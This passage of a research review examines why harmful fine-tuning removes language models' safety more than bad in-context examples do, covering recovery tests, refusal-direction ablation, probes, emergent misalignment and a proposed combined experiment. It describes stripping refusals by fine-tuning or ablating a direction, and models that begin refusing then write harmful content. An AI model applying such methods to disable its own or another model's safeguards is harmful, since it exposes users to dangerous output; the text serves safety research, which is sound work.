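One result from the longer run counts against the masking interpretation. Training on 5,000 Alpaca examples cut the Llama Align-256 model's accuracy on MMLU, a broad multiple-choice exam, from 66.5% to 30.6%, where guessing would give 25%. The 50 safety examples restored its refusals but raised its exam accuracy only to 32.7%. If the lower score reflects lost knowledge, the model can regain its refusals without regaining most of that knowledge, which suggests that refusing takes few examples to teach. The score could also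 have fallen because the model became worse at using the exam's format, so the evidence is only suggestive.

### How the training method affects recovery

The method of harmful training matters as well as its amount. In *The Art of (Mis)alignment*, Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026) used six fine-tuning methods to make safety-trained models harmful, and then the same six to make them safe again. They measured harmfulness by a majority vote of three judge models on the responses to 1,900 requests.

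Recovery was often incomplete. In Llama-3.1-8B, direct preference optimisation (DPO) restored safety best overall but lowered the model's general ability, and it was no longer the best method when the model had been made harmful with low-rank adapters. Only ORPO made Gemma-2-9B harmful, and four of the six methods then restored some of its safety.

The Gemma-2 models trained with five of the six harmful methods stayed safe, but further safety training with low-rank adapters or ORPO raised their harmful response rates. A recovery experiment can therefore underestimate how much safety survived the harmful training if the recovery training itself makes the model less safe.

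Zhang and colleagues also alternated harmful training and safety training on Llama for five rounds. Both gradually became less effective. If each round only switched a control on or off, every round should have been as effective as the first. The decline suggests that repeated training leaves changes behind, though general degradation of the model could also explain it.

They then examined which words Gemma-2 predicted at each layer for one harmful request. The later layers still predicted mostly words of apology after training with low-rank adapters, but predicted harmful words after ORPO. The team describes ORPO as overwriting the model's safety. However, the low-rank adapters had failed to make Gemma harmful, so its continued apologies are unsurprising. In Llama, which both methods made harmful, most repair methods reduced harmfulness about as much after ORPO as after low-rank adaptation.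 If ORPO had erased safety and the adapters had only masked it, safety should have been harder to restore after ORPO. But comparing final harmfulness rates after repair with a fixed dataset could miss such a difference, because it doesn't measure how many examples each model needed to recover.

### Recovery from a refusal prefix

Guo and colleagues also restored some safety without further training by starting the damaged models' replies with a fixed refusal phrase, such as "I'm sorry", and letting the models continue. The harmful response rate fell from 85.7% to 34.85% for the Llama Align-256 model and from 59.6% to 2.12% for Align-10k. They argue that the phrase contains no information about safety, so the models must have kept their safety-relevant representations.

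This argument fails if a model without safety training responds to the phrase the same way. Qi and colleagues had already tested this with five refusal phrases on pretrained models. The last column shows how far each phrase lowered the log-odds of a harmful answer.

| Model | No prefix | With a refusal prefix | Fall in log-odds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1 Align-256, after 100 Alpaca examples | 85.7% | 34.85% | 2.4 |
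| Llama-3.1 Align-10k, after 100 Alpaca examples | 59.6% | 2.12% | 4.2 |
| Llama-2-7B, pretrained only | 68.6% | 2.1% to 16.4% | 2.4 to 4.6 |
| Gemma-7B, pretrained only | 85.4% | 1.0% to 14.1% | 3.6 to 6.4 |

Both damaged models' results fall within the range for a Llama model that never had safety training. Recovery under a refusal prefix therefore does not prove that any effect of safety training remains.

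The difference between Align-256 and Align-10k is better evidence, because the two models had the same ordinary fine-tuning, prefix and judge. The prefix had a much larger effect on the model with more safety training. It also had a larger effect than "I apologize" had on pretrained Llama-2, where the log-odds fell by 2.6. Some effect of the 10,000 safety examples probably survived the fine-tuning. It could be a better grasp of which requests are harmful, or practice at continuing a refusal after the first few words, since the examples contained thousands of refusals.

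An experimenter could separate these possibilities by also using the prefix on harmless requests. A model that still tells harmful requests from harmless ones might apologise and then help with the harmless ones, while a model that has only learned how refusals continue would refuse both kinds. The experiment also needs a pretrained copy of the same Llama model, fine-tuned on the same 100 Alpaca examples, because the Llama-2 figures come from an older model and a different judge.

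### Longer answers can speed up recovery

The repair data can also differ from the harmful data in ways unrelated to safety. Rao and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct first on risky financial advice, then on safe answers to the same questions, and then on the risky advice again. They measured emergent misalignment on eight harmless questions, with 50 answers to each.

The misaligned model returned to good behaviour within about 40 safe examples. It then stayed well behaved when the team trained it on the risky advice again. But the safe answers, which GPT-4o had written, were much longer than the risky ones. After the team shortened the safe answers to match, training on the risky advice could misalign the repaired model again.

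The paper is inconsistent about whether response length also explains the speed of recovery. According to the abstract, rapid realignment largely disappears after controlling for length. The claim in the results section is only that the model can go through repeated cycles of misalignment and recovery, and a figure caption still describes recovery soon after the lengths were matched. The firmest conclusion is that response length affected how durable the repair seemed. Its effect on the number of examples needed is less certain.

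Answer length could matter for three reasons. Training on 40 examples of 300 tokens gives a model four times as much text as training on 40 examples of 75 tokens. Long answers also leave room for warnings and qualifications, which a judge may reward. A model that has learned to write long answers may also behave differently because its answers no longer resemble the short, risky ones. Savings should therefore be calculated in tokens as well as examples, using safety examples of the same length for the damaged and never-aligned models. The earlier finding that 200 benign samples removed the misalignment of a GPT-4o model trained on insecure code should also be checked for effects of length.

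### Misbehaviour that ordinary questions miss

A repair can be incomplete even with thousands of examples. In *Conditional misalignment*, Dubiński, Betley and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned GPT-4o on insecure code and then on up to 10,000 helpful and harmless chat answers. They asked the model the usual eight questions, first with no system prompt and then with a system prompt instructing it to write its answer as a Python string, which resembles the code it had trained on.

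After 10,000 good examples, the model almost never gave a misaligned answer to the plain questions. With the coding prompt, the rate was about 10 times higher, at 0.41%. GPT-4o without fine-tuning had a rate of zero with the same prompt. GPT-4.1 and DeepSeek-V3.1 showed the same pattern, and so did a model repaired with Alpaca questions instead.

The remaining effect was small. The team collected 2,400 answers, 100 to each question from each of three training runs, so a rate of 0.41% is about 10 misaligned answers. A ratio between such small counts is very uncertain. In earlier work, after the same kind of harmful training, coding contexts raised GPT-4o's misalignment rate from 20% to 65%. The good examples therefore removed nearly all of the misbehaviour in coding contexts as well.

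The effect was larger when the team mixed the good and bad data in one training run. When insecure code made up 20% of the mixture, GPT-4o gave misaligned answers to fewer than 0.4% of the plain questions but to 22.3% of those with the coding prompt. Dubiński and colleagues also cite MacDiarmid and colleagues (2025), who found that safety training on chat conversations removed misalignment from chat tests, but that up to 70% of it remained on some tests where the model acted as an agent.

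These results suggest that later safety training may mask the misbehaviour, just as harmful training may mask safety. A quick recovery would then mean that the model has kept both sets of behaviour and can switch easily between them. Savings would also depend on the test. For example, a repair might need 1,000 examples to reach a target rate on plain questions, but more than 10,000 to reach the same rate on prompts that resemble the harmful data.

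An experimenter could look for hidden misbehaviour by running a savings test in reverse, comparing how many bad examples it takes to misalign the repaired model and a copy that never had harmful training. If the repaired model needs far fewer, the safety training probably masked its misbehaviour rather than removing it.

### Controls for a recovery test

The most important control is a model that gets the same instruction tuning as the safety-trained model, but without the safety examples, and then the same harmful training, so that the two differ only in whether they were ever trained to be safe. An ordinary pretrained model is a poor control because it would also have to learn to hold a conversation, which would increase $n_{\text{never}}$ and exaggerate the savings.

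*Lost but not erased* (2026) uses a similar design to look for traces of a forgotten language in neural speech models. Some models had learned one language and then another, as an adopted child might, while others had learned only the second. The experimenters then trained both kinds on the first language, testing them every 100 steps and interpolating between tests to estimate when each model reached a fixed accuracy. To find which layers gave the advantage, they also swapped groups of layers between the two kinds of model.

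Counting steps in this way would solve a problem with the one-example result. If a damaged model and a never-aligned model both needed one example, the minimum possible, the savings would appear to be zero even if one model needed two training steps and the other needed 50.

A repaired model also has to answer harmless requests, including ones that sound dangerous. *Safety Offset Learning* (2026) reports two training sets that had only refusals as target answers, one with varied refusals and the other with a single fixed sentence. Both lowered the harmful response rate to zero, but neither produced a model that refused selectively. The models in *Safety at One Shot* didn't refuse everything, because they kept their scores on mathematics, database queries and general conversation. Those tests would not detect refusals of harmless questions about medicines or locks.

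If harmful training only hides a model's safety, the restored safety should also withstand later training as well as the original does. *Alignment via Training Against Probes Without Losing Monitorability* (2026) took a version of Llama 3 8B Instruct whose refusals had been disabled and trained it to be safe again. One resulting model looked as safe as the original on an ordinary test, with a harmfulness score of 0.09 on a scale from 0 to 1. After fine-tuning on 400 harmless conversations, its score rose to 0.83, while the original Llama model scored 0.12 after the same training. The paper suggests, but did not test, that the new safety was fragile because later training easily overrides a small adapter. If repaired models generally prove this fragile, their safety was probably rebuilt rather than uncovered.

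The experiment should measure savings after several lengths of harmful training. In the small networks with deleted rules, savings were large at first and mostly disappeared later, so a single measurement could support either masking or erasure, depending on when training stopped. It would also help to measure savings for a harmless habit that the model has learned and then forgotten, such as ending its answers with a proverb. If the model relearns that habit with as little training as it needs to relearn refusal, savings are a general property of fine-tuning and are weak evidence of how safety is stored.

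### Recovery after bad examples in a prompt

Large savings after harmful training would show that the training left something intact, but they would not explain why training misaligns a model more than a prompt does. A prompt leaves all the weights intact, so something survives in both cases, and this can't account for the difference between them.

Recovery can also be very quick when the bad examples are in a prompt. Deleting the examples restores the model completely without training, and the model can recover even if they stay. In Chen and colleagues' experiment, one refusal at the end of the prompt undid most of the effect of 32 harmful examples on Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. In *Safety at One Shot*, training on one refusal also repaired the same model after harmful training. The results are not directly comparable, because the tests and the numbers of harmful examples were different and the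 training repeated the refusal 10 times. But they give no reason to think that recovery is easy in one case and hard in the other.

A fair comparison would misalign two copies of a model with the same bad examples, one through training and the other through its prompt, then give each copy the same good examples by the same method as the bad ones. Both copies should have the same harmful response rate when recovery starts, because otherwise a difference in recovery may only reflect how much the bad examples affected each copy. Suppose the bad examples raise the log-odds of a harmful answer by 4 in training and by 2 in a prompt, and each good example lowers them by 0.5. The trained model then needs eight good examples to undo the damage and the prompted model needs four, even though both recover at the same rate per example.

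The experimenter should also try to repair the trained model with good examples in its prompt. If one refusal in the prompt worked as well on the trained model as on the prompted one, training would probably have shifted a balance that context can still shift back. Berczi and colleagues tried something similar with the GPT-4.1 model trained on facts about Hitler. They put contrary facts in its prompt, and this worked much less well after five passes of training than after two. They did not try to repair the model with further training, so it is unknown whether the five-pass model would have been as hard to restore that way.

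## Reading the model's internal representations

A recovery test infers what survived harmful training from how quickly a model relearns to refuse. Experimenters can also examine the model's activations to see whether it still represents which requests are harmful. Masking and shallow safety predict that it does, while erasure predicts that it doesn't. Activations can also show whether bad examples in a prompt change the model's internal representations in the same way as training on those examples.

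### From activations to a direction

The simplest method is difference in means. An experimenter runs a model on a set $H$ of harmful requests and a set $B$ of harmless ones, and records the activations $h(x)$ for each request $x$ at one layer and one token, often the last token of the prompt. Subtracting the harmless average from the harmful average gives a direction $r$, and dividing by its length gives the same direction with length 1:

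$$r=\frac{1}{|H|}\sum_{x\in H}h(x)-\frac{1}{|B|}\sum_{x\in B}h(x),\qquad \hat r=\frac{r}{\lVert r\rVert}.$$

Real models use thousands of numbers per token at each layer, but two are enough to show the method. These are invented.

| Request | Activation | Score along $\hat r$ | Activation after ablation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harmless A | (0, 1) | 0.8 | (−0.48, 0.36) |
| Harmless B | (2, 1) | 2.0 | (0.8, −0.6) |
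| Harmful A | (3, 5) | 5.8 | (−0.48, 0.36) |
| Harmful B | (5, 5) | 7.0 | (0.8, −0.6) |

The averages are (4, 5) for the harmful requests and (1, 1) for the harmless ones, so $r=(3,4)$. Its length is 5, which makes $\hat r=(0.6,0.8)$. The score of harmful request B is 0.6 × 5 + 0.8 × 5 = 7.

A probe turns scores like these into a classification. A logistic probe computes

$$p(\text{harmful}\mid h)=\sigma(w^{\top}h+b),$$

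and training adjusts $w$ and $b$ until the correct labels are as probable as possible on a set of labelled requests. With $w=\hat r$ and $b=-3.9$, the threshold lies halfway between the average scores of 6.4 and 1.4, and the probe classifies all four requests correctly. Experimenters test real probes on requests left out of the training set. They often report the AUC, here the chance that a random harmful request scores higher than a random harmless one. The AUC depends only on the ranking, so it ignores the threshold.

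Even a perfect probe shows only that the activations contain some information, not that the model uses it. Suppose the second number in the activation is 5 for harmful requests and 1 for harmless ones, but the model refuses whenever the first number exceeds 2.5 and doesn't use the second. A probe that reads only the second number would always distinguish harmful requests from harmless ones, but setting that number to zero would not change any of the model's replies.

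To test for a causal role, experimenters change the activations while the model runs. Ablation removes the part of the activation that lies along the direction, and addition moves the activation along it:

$$h'=h-\hat r\,(\hat r^{\top}h)\quad\text{(ablation)},\qquad h'=h+r\quad\text{(addition)}.$$

In the example, ablation gives harmful request A the same activation as harmless request A, and does the same for the two B requests. The first number is then below 2.5 for every request, so the model answers them all. Adding $r$ to the harmless activations turns them into (3, 5) and (5, 5), so the model refuses both. The direction passes both causal tests even though half of what it measures is irrelevant to this model. Such tests can show that a direction overlaps with something the model uses, but not that the two are identical.

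Arditi, Obeso and colleagues (2024), in *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction*, applied both interventions to 13 open chat models with up to 72 billion parameters. They computed candidate directions from 128 harmful and 128 harmless instructions, at every layer and at each template token after the instruction. Each model's refusal direction was the candidate that best controlled refusal on separate validation requests while changing little else. The models normally refused nearly all of 100 harmful test requests, but ablating the direction made them answer many of them. Adding it made them refuse harmless requests, including one about the benefits of yoga.

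Refusal does not always depend on this direction alone. The team also changed the weights so that the model could no longer represent the direction, which has the same effect as ablation. Llama-2-7B-Chat then gave harmful answers to 79.9% of test requests without a system prompt, but to only 22.6% with its default one. The system prompt must have produced those extra refusals without using the direction. In Qwen 7B, the system prompt made little difference.

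### Three points where a refusal can fail

A model may fail to recognise that a request is harmful. It may recognise the harm but not start to refuse, or it may start to refuse and then comply anyway. The harmful response rate counts all three as the same failure.

In *No Two Devils Alike*, Leong, Cheng and colleagues (2024) measured them separately in Llama-2-7B-Chat. They trained one copy on 10 harmful requests with harmful answers, and another on 10 examples that gave the model an obedient identity. Both copies scored about 4.5 out of 5 for harmfulness, up from nearly 1, so the two were hard to distinguish with a behavioural test.

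The team tested recognition by fitting a difference-in-means probe to the original model and applying it unchanged to both copies. They measured the change in the logits of common opening words such as "Sorry" to see whether the copies would start to refuse. They then started the copies' replies with up to 50 tokens of a refusal and compared the rate of unsafe answers with the rate without that opening.

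| Stage | Trained on harmful examples | Trained on an obedient identity |
|---|---|---|
| Recognising harm | Probe works from about layer 14 but gets much worse after layer 19 | Probe works about as well as in the original |
| Starting to refuse | Logits of suppressed openings fall by 7.0 on average | Logits of suppressed openings fall by 3.9 on average |
| Completing a refusal | Unsafe rate stays at about half its usual level | Unsafe rate falls less |

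Two training runs can therefore lead a model to give harmful answers at the same rate but change it internally in different ways. The same could be true of a prompt and a training run.

### Recognition after harmful training

Leong and colleagues conclude that training on harmful examples disrupts the harmfulness signal in the upper layers. But a probe fitted before training can also fail because training has changed how the model encodes the signal, for example by rotating it into another direction.

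Fitting a new probe after training avoids this problem. In *Trained on Harm, Still Refusing*, Tian, Li and colleagues (2026) fitted new probes to three models that they had trained on 300 harmful examples. The models complied with at least 97% of harmful cybersecurity requests, yet the new probes' AUC in the late layers stayed above 0.97. A new probe can't show that the original safety mechanism is intact, as Tian and colleagues acknowledge, because it will find usable information wherever training has put it.

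Lee, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Refusal Localizes, the Damage Relocates*, kept the old probe and looked at how it failed. They trained six models on 100 harmful examples each and took 72 measurements across different layers and training runs. The old probe still ranked requests fairly well, with an AUC between 0.75 and 0.995, but with its old threshold, accuracy was 60% or lower in 49 of the 72 measurements.

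In the invented example, suppose training subtracts $r$ from every activation. The harmful requests then score 0.8 and 2.0, and the harmless ones −4.2 and −3.0. The harmful requests still rank above the harmless ones, so the AUC is 1. But every score is now below the probe's threshold of 3.9, so the probe labels all four requests harmless and its accuracy is 50%. Lee and colleagues found that accuracy tended to be lowest where the scores had moved furthest. If the model's later layers also rely on something like a fixed threshold, the same shift could stop refusals without removing any information about which requests are harmful. That would be a simple form of masking, but the probe can't show that the model has such a threshold.

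The surviving signal may also have little to do with safety training. A classifier given only which words were in each request reached an AUC of about 0.84. Pretrained models without safety training reached 0.907 to 0.944, compared with 0.946 to 0.976 for their safety-trained versions. These results count against the idea that harmful training erases a model's knowledge of harm, but they don't show that anything safety training added is still there. They also don't favor either masking or shallow safety over the other.

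### Recognition without refusal

The direction that Arditi and colleagues found separates harmful from harmless requests and also controls refusal, so it could represent either harmfulness or the decision to refuse. Zhao, Huang and colleagues (*LLMs Encode Harmfulness and Refusal Separately*, 2025) distinguished the two by comparing activations at two tokens. At the last token of the user's instruction, activations clustered by whether the request was harmful, even when the model wrongly accepted or refused it. At the last token of the whole prompt, after the template markers, they clustered by whether the model would refuse.

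Adding a direction from either token made models refuse harmless requests, so refusals alone couldn't show that the directions had different roles. The team therefore followed each request with a question about whether it could cause harm, to which the model had to answer "Certainly" for yes or "No" for no. This paired the agreeable word with harmful requests. Adding the harmfulness direction to a harmless request changed the answer from "No" to "Certainly", while adding the refusal direction generally left it at "No". This is much better evidence of two separate representations than a pair of accurate probes would be.

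Some hostile prompts weakened the refusal signal but left the harmfulness signal largely intact. In Qwen2, a detector that read the harmfulness signal identified 75% of the persuasive harmful prompts that had got past the model's refusals, compared with 17.8% for Llama Guard 3, a separate safety classifier. Harmful fine-tuning also had little effect on the harmfulness signal. If both prompts and training can stop refusals with little effect on this signal, its persistence can't explain why training is more effective.

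These prompts used persuasion, templates and adversarial suffixes, not lists of bad examples. The earlier finding that 32 harmful examples move a request's activations towards those of harmless requests could reflect weaker recognition of harm, weaker refusal or both. Measuring the activations at both tokens as examples are added would show which.

### Refusals that turn into harmful answers

Tian and colleagues also looked at what happens after a refusal begins. They trained Qwen2.5-Coder-7B-Instruct on harmful coding examples and tested it on 110 harmful requests. In 83 cases the model began to refuse and then wrote harmful content. These included 22 of the 32 requests where the initial probability of refusal was above 0.9. An experimenter who counted refusal phrases could have recorded all 83 replies as safe.

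The shallow-safety explanation doesn't predict this on its own, because even pretrained models can usually continue a refusal. When Qi and colleagues began pretrained Llama-2-7B's responses with a refusal phrase, its harmful response rate fell to less than a quarter of its original level. In the copies that Leong and colleagues trained, the rate stayed at about half its original level even after a 50-token refusal. The comparison is rough because the requests and judges were different, but it suggests that harmful training does more than undo a preference for certain opening words. It may also teach a model to comply after it has begun to refuse.

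### Do prompts and training change the same thing?

To study emergent misalignment, experimenters compute directions from answers instead of requests. A misalignment direction is the average activation over misaligned answers minus the average over aligned ones. In *Convergent Linear Representations of Emergent Misalignment* (2025), Soligo, Turner and colleagues computed one from a single misaligned model. According to the summary in *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*, adding this direction to the original model's activations made that model misaligned, and ablating it from many different misaligned models made them better aligned.

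Haseeb and Tahir (2026) asked in *Do Emergent Misalignment Models Share a Circuit?* whether emergently misaligned models also share components. They trained three copies of Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct on bad medical, financial and extreme-sports advice. For each copy, they ranked 368 attention heads by how far each head moved the original model towards that copy's misalignment direction. Three heads were in the top five for all three copies. They then replaced the outputs of each copy's top five heads with those of the original model.

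| Training data | Misaligned answers | With the top five heads replaced | With random heads replaced |
|---|---|---|---|
| Medical | 38.9% | 22.9% | 33.5% |
| Financial | 50.7% | 12.5% | 55.3% |
| Sports | 41.7% | 11.1% | 42.6% |

The heads contribute to the misbehaviour but don't account for all of it, especially in the medical model. The test used only nine questions, and the example answers that defined all three directions came from the medical model. More importantly for the susceptibility gap, both studies compared trained models only with one another. They are evidence that different training sets can cause similar internal changes, but neither tested whether bad examples in a prompt also cause them.

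*Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* describes a "toxic persona" feature in GPT-4o that becomes more active after training on bad advice and is also strongly active on hostile prompts that tell the model to adopt a persona. The researchers used a sparse autoencoder, a second network that breaks activations down into a large set of features, only a few of which are active at once. From 2.1 million features, they selected the 1,000 whose activation increased most after the training, then steered the model with each. The toxic persona feature, which is most active on quotes from morally dubious characters, had the strongest effect. Increasing it misaligned the original GPT-4o, and decreasing it suppressed misalignment in the trained models.

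Prompts and training can therefore activate the same feature, but the experiment didn't give them matching content. The prompts explicitly asked for a character, while the training data consisted of bad advice. The feature may also respond to text about a toxic character without the model taking on that character. Even in trained models, the feature can become active without visible misbehaviour. When 5% of the training data was bad, the feature was already more active, but the misalignment score was still zero.

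Persona vectors connect prompting and training more directly. Chen and colleagues (2025), a different team from the one that studied many-shot attacks, computed these vectors from prompted models and applied them to fine-tuned ones. As *What Models Express, Suppress, and Resist* (2026) describes, the experimenter instructs a model to show a trait in one set of responses and avoid it in another, then subtracts the second set's average activation from the first's. According to *Where is the Mind?* (2026), the team used the vectors to predict and control the personality changes that narrow fine-tuning caused.

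This is good evidence that a direction found through prompting can matter in a trained model. But it doesn't compare prompting and training on the same data, because the prompt instructs the model to show a trait instead of giving it bad examples. The model can follow that instruction without inferring anything from examples, and the number of examples can't be matched. *Personality Vector* (2025) has a similar limitation. It compares the activations of a personality-prompted model and a personality-trained model on the same questionnaire, but the prompt contains an instruction. A matched comparison would need to put the training examples themselves in the prompt.

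A shared direction would not be surprising. *Tracing Persona Vectors Through LLM Pretraining* (2026) reports that persona directions from early in the pretraining of OLMo-3-7B still steer the finished model. If the direction exists before safety training begins, both prompts and later training can use it. Finding a shared direction would also not distinguish between the unequal-dose and different-update explanations, because both predict one.

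### When similar directions hide different learning

Training on harmless data can shift a model's activations in almost the same direction as training on harmful data. In *Trait-space Monitoring for Emergent Misalignment During Supervised Finetuning*, Nghiem, Ho and colleagues (2026) used opposing system prompts to find directions for seven traits, including harmlessness, honesty and power-seeking. They then trained four models on various datasets and tracked how the models' average activations moved along these directions. In Llama and Gemma, training on school mathematics and training on bad medical advice shifted activations in essentially the same direction but by different amounts.

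The size of a model's shift along the main axis wasn't a reliable guide to misalignment either. Two Llama runs moved equally far, but one gave misaligned answers 4.0% of the time and the other 29.2%. The full pattern across all seven traits was more informative, and monitors that used it missed only 1.8% of the misaligned checkpoints from datasets they had not been fitted to. Experimenters who compare prompting with training should therefore report more than one similarity score.

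Similar shifts can also arise because the inputs are similar. If training changes a weight matrix from $W$ to $W+\Delta W$, the output for an input $h$ changes by $h\,\Delta W$. The output for a second input close to $h$ changes by nearly the same amount, regardless of what the training data contained. *Aligned Data Can Induce Misalignment via Context Confusion* (2026) uses this argument to explain why training questions and test questions shift alike during fine-tuning. Zhang and colleagues, in their work on what shapes emergent misalignment, also found similar shifts. At the last prompt token, the shifts were more similar when the two kinds of question had more similar activations before training. Two training runs might therefore appear to share a misalignment direction partly because their questions have the same format.

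Averaging can also hide differences. Suppose bad examples in a prompt shift the activations by (3, 4) on each of two test questions, while training shifts them by (6, 8) on one question and not at all on the other. The average shift is (3, 4) in both cases, so the directions match even though the prompt changed both answers and training changed only one. A model that has learned to misbehave only in certain contexts could produce this pattern.

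### Is there a separate region for safety?

Ponkshe, Shah and colleagues (2025), in *Safety Subspaces are Not Distinct*, offer evidence that safety does not occupy its own part of a model. They compared the weights of pretrained models with those of their instruction-tuned versions and found the directions in which the weights had changed most. Restricting further training to these directions, rather than to random ones, made harmful training more harmful and mathematics training more useful. If the directions were specific to safety, the restriction should have mainly affected safety. Removing the directions from a mixed training update reduced both harm and usefulness.

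The team also compared activations for mathematics problems with activations for two sets of harmful prompts. They found the directions that accounted for most of the activations in each set, and measured the overlap

$$\frac{\lVert Q_1^{\top}Q_2\rVert_F^2}{\min(k_1,k_2)},$$

where $Q_1$ and $Q_2$ contain the $k_1$ and $k_2$ main directions of the two sets. The result is 0 if the sets share no directions and 1 if one set's directions lie entirely within the other's. The two harmful sets did not consistently overlap more with each other than with the mathematics problems.

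This result is compatible with the success of probes and the refusal direction because the methods measure different things. In the two-number example, the strongest single direction for the harmful requests and the strongest for the harmless ones have an overlap of 0.89, yet a probe separates the requests perfectly. The largest components of an activation may reflect grammar or topic, while a smaller component controls refusal. Ponkshe and colleagues have good evidence against a large region devoted to safety, but they didn't test single directions like the one Arditi and colleagues ablated.

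These results complicate the masking explanation. If safety training adds a thin control, that control may use the same weights as much of the model's other behaviour, so harmless training could damage it by accident.

### When the refusal direction stops controlling refusal

A direction that controls refusal in a model may no longer do so after further training. Ruellan and Benavides-Prado (2026), in *Preserving Safety During Sequential Fine-Tuning*, trained two chat models on harmless coding, summarising and science-question tasks, one after another. In some runs they mixed in 500 safety examples, most of them refusals of harmful requests. They trained the model either to reproduce the written answers to these examples or to match the original model's token scores on them.

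After training, they recomputed the refusal direction and measured its cosine similarity to the original, where 1 means an identical direction. They also ablated each model's current direction and measured the share of refusals that disappeared.

| Model and training | Similarity to original direction | Harmful response rate | Refusals removed by ablation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-8B, original | 1.000 | 5.8% | 69% |
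| Tasks only | 0.891 | 38.3% | 65% |
| Tasks and written answers | 0.827 | 1.2% | 6% |
| Tasks and original scores | 0.995 | 4.9% | 71% |
| Mistral-7B, original | 1.000 | 52.1% | 42% |
| Tasks only | 0.737 | 69.6% | None; refusals rose |
| Tasks and written answers | 0.718 | 1.0% | 19% |
| Tasks and original scores | 0.976 | 46.7% | 32% |

In both models, the direction differed most from the original in the safest version. Training on tasks alone also rotated the direction, but it made the models less safe. An experimenter who saw only the rotation could not tell whether safety had improved or worsened.

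After training on written answers, Llama refused every harmful request in this test, and removing its refusal direction stopped only 6% of those refusals. Either the model had learned another way to refuse, or the direction controlling refusal had moved. Ruellan and Benavides-Prado could have missed such a move because they used one fixed layer and token position per model, whereas Arditi and colleagues searched for the most effective ones. This version of Llama also refused harmless requests more often, so it may have become more likely to refuse in general rather than better at responding to harmful requests.

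Recovery tests have the same problem, because a model that refuses again after harmful training may not be using its original mechanism. Ablating the original refusal direction in the repaired model would help show whether the mechanism is the same, but only if that direction controlled refusal in the original model and the experimenter also checks other layers.

### Comparing the two routes on the same examples

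For a matched comparison of internal changes, an experimenter would use the same bad examples $D_{\text{bad}}$ in the prompt and in training, with equally long harmless examples as a control for each. For every test question $q$, the two shifts are

$$s_{\text{prompt}}(q)=h(D_{\text{bad}},q;\theta)-h(D_{\text{harmless}},q;\theta),$$

$$s_{\text{train}}(q)=h(q;\theta_{\text{bad}})-h(q;\theta_{\text{harmless}}).$$

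Computing the shifts separately for each question shows whether they match only on average. The experimenter would then compute one misalignment direction from the prompted model and another from the trained model, and ablate each one in both models. If ablating each direction suppressed misbehaviour in both models, prompting and training would share a causal pathway and not just produce similar shifts.

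In their simplest forms, the unequal-dose and different-update explanations both imply that misbehaviour depends only on how far a model has moved along the shared direction. A prompted model and a trained model that have moved equally far should therefore misbehave equally often. If the trained model misbehaved much more, training would have changed something that neither explanation includes. Matching rates would fit both explanations and so would not distinguish between them.

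## One experiment that combines the designs

Suppose prompted and trained models misbehave equally often after equal shifts in their activations. That result fits two explanations, unequal dose and different updates, but only unequal dose predicts that the gap closes when the doses are equal. Combining tests can separate other explanations too. For example, shallow safety, erasure and a change of prior all predict little savings, but only shallow safety clearly predicts that deeper safety training shrinks the gap.

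However, the results have to come from the same model. In *Identically Trained Language Models Break on Different Jailbreaks*, Chang, Kuo and colleagues (2026) gave 75 small pretrained models, three for each of 25 datasets, the same safety training twice, changing only the order of the examples. The most effective of 91 templates for hostile prompts was the same for both models in 67% of comparisons between two copies of one pretrained model, but in only 27% of comparisons between models pretrained separately on the same data. If such similar models fail in different ways, it isn't safe to combine a dose result from Llama with a savings result from Qwen.

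### The conditions

The experiment needs an open model with a public pretrained checkpoint and public data for later training. The experimenter trains three starting models from that checkpoint, each on the same number of examples. The first model gets only harmless conversations. The second, the ordinary model, gets the same mix with some conversations replaced by refusals of harmful requests. The third, the deepened model, gets the same requests and refusals as the second, but half of its refusals come after the opening of a harmful answer.

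Each starting model then gets the same bad advice, either in its prompt or in training, with 8, 32 or 128 examples. Every condition has a control with harmless answers to the same questions. Including the controls, that makes 36 conditions (3 × 2 × 3 × 2), plus the three untouched models.

After the largest dose, every trained model goes through recovery training on the same safety examples in the same order, with tests after 1, 2, 5, 10, 20, 50 and 100 steps. The model without safety training goes through the same harmful training and recovery, and serves as the control for calculating savings. The prompted models and a second copy of each trained model get the safety examples in their prompts instead.

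The tests after recovery should include many questions, some in a format that resembles the bad examples. When Dubiński and colleagues tested their repaired GPT-4o with a coding prompt, they found substantial remaining misalignment on only two of the eight questions, so a test with fewer questions could easily have missed it.

The experimenter probes the activations before the bad examples, after them and after recovery, each time with both the original probe and a newly fitted one. The experiment also needs two behavioural measures, the harmful response rate to test for shallow safety and the emergent misalignment rate to compare the results with those of the model that had no safety training.

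### The pattern each explanation predicts

Suppose the ordinary model has a gap of 2 in log-odds when it sees far more examples in training than in the prompt. The table gives the gaps each explanation predicts, if it is the only cause, when training and the prompt contain the same number of examples. The numbers are invented.

| Explanation | Gap without safety training | Gap with ordinary safety | Gap with deepened safety | Savings | Signal of harmfulness after harmful training |
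|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unequal dose | 0 | 0 | 0 | No prediction | No prediction |
| Shallow safety | 0 | 2 | 0 | Little | Survives |
| Prompt-only coverage | 0 | 2 | 2 | No prediction | No prediction |
| Masking | 0 | 2 | 2, or less if the control acts on the opening tokens | Large | Survives |
| Erasure | 0 | 2 | No prediction | Little | Falls to the level without safety training, or lower |
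| Different updates | 2 | 2 | 2 | Little | No prediction |
| Null | 2 | 2 | 2 | No prediction | No prediction |

The erasure row assumes that harmful training destroys something safety training added. The "different updates" hypothesis and the null hypothesis predict the same gaps because both can be true at the same time.

### A worked example

Real results will probably fall between these rows. Suppose the experiment gives the following rates of misaligned answers to unrelated questions at 128 examples. These numbers are also invented.

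| Starting model | Bad examples in the prompt | Training on bad examples | Gap in log-odds |
|---|---|---|---|
| No safety training | 20% | 30% | 0.54 |
| Ordinary safety | 5% | 30% | 2.10 |
| Deepened safety | 5% | 15% | 1.21 |

The ordinary model has a gap of 2.10 even with equal numbers of examples in the prompt and in training, so the number of examples can't be the cause. The gap is 0.54 without any safety training, so safety training accounts for the other 1.56 (the difference-in-differences). Deepening the safety training removes 0.89 of this, a little over half, which supports the shallow-safety explanation. Some other effect of safety training must account for the remaining 0.67.

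Suppose the ordinary model recovers from harmful training in 10 steps and the model without safety training needs 50. Savings are then 80%, which counts against erasure. If the probes also show that the signal of harmfulness survived, masking could explain the remaining 0.67. With only the recovery test, an experimenter would have found the same savings but could have attributed the whole gap to masking.

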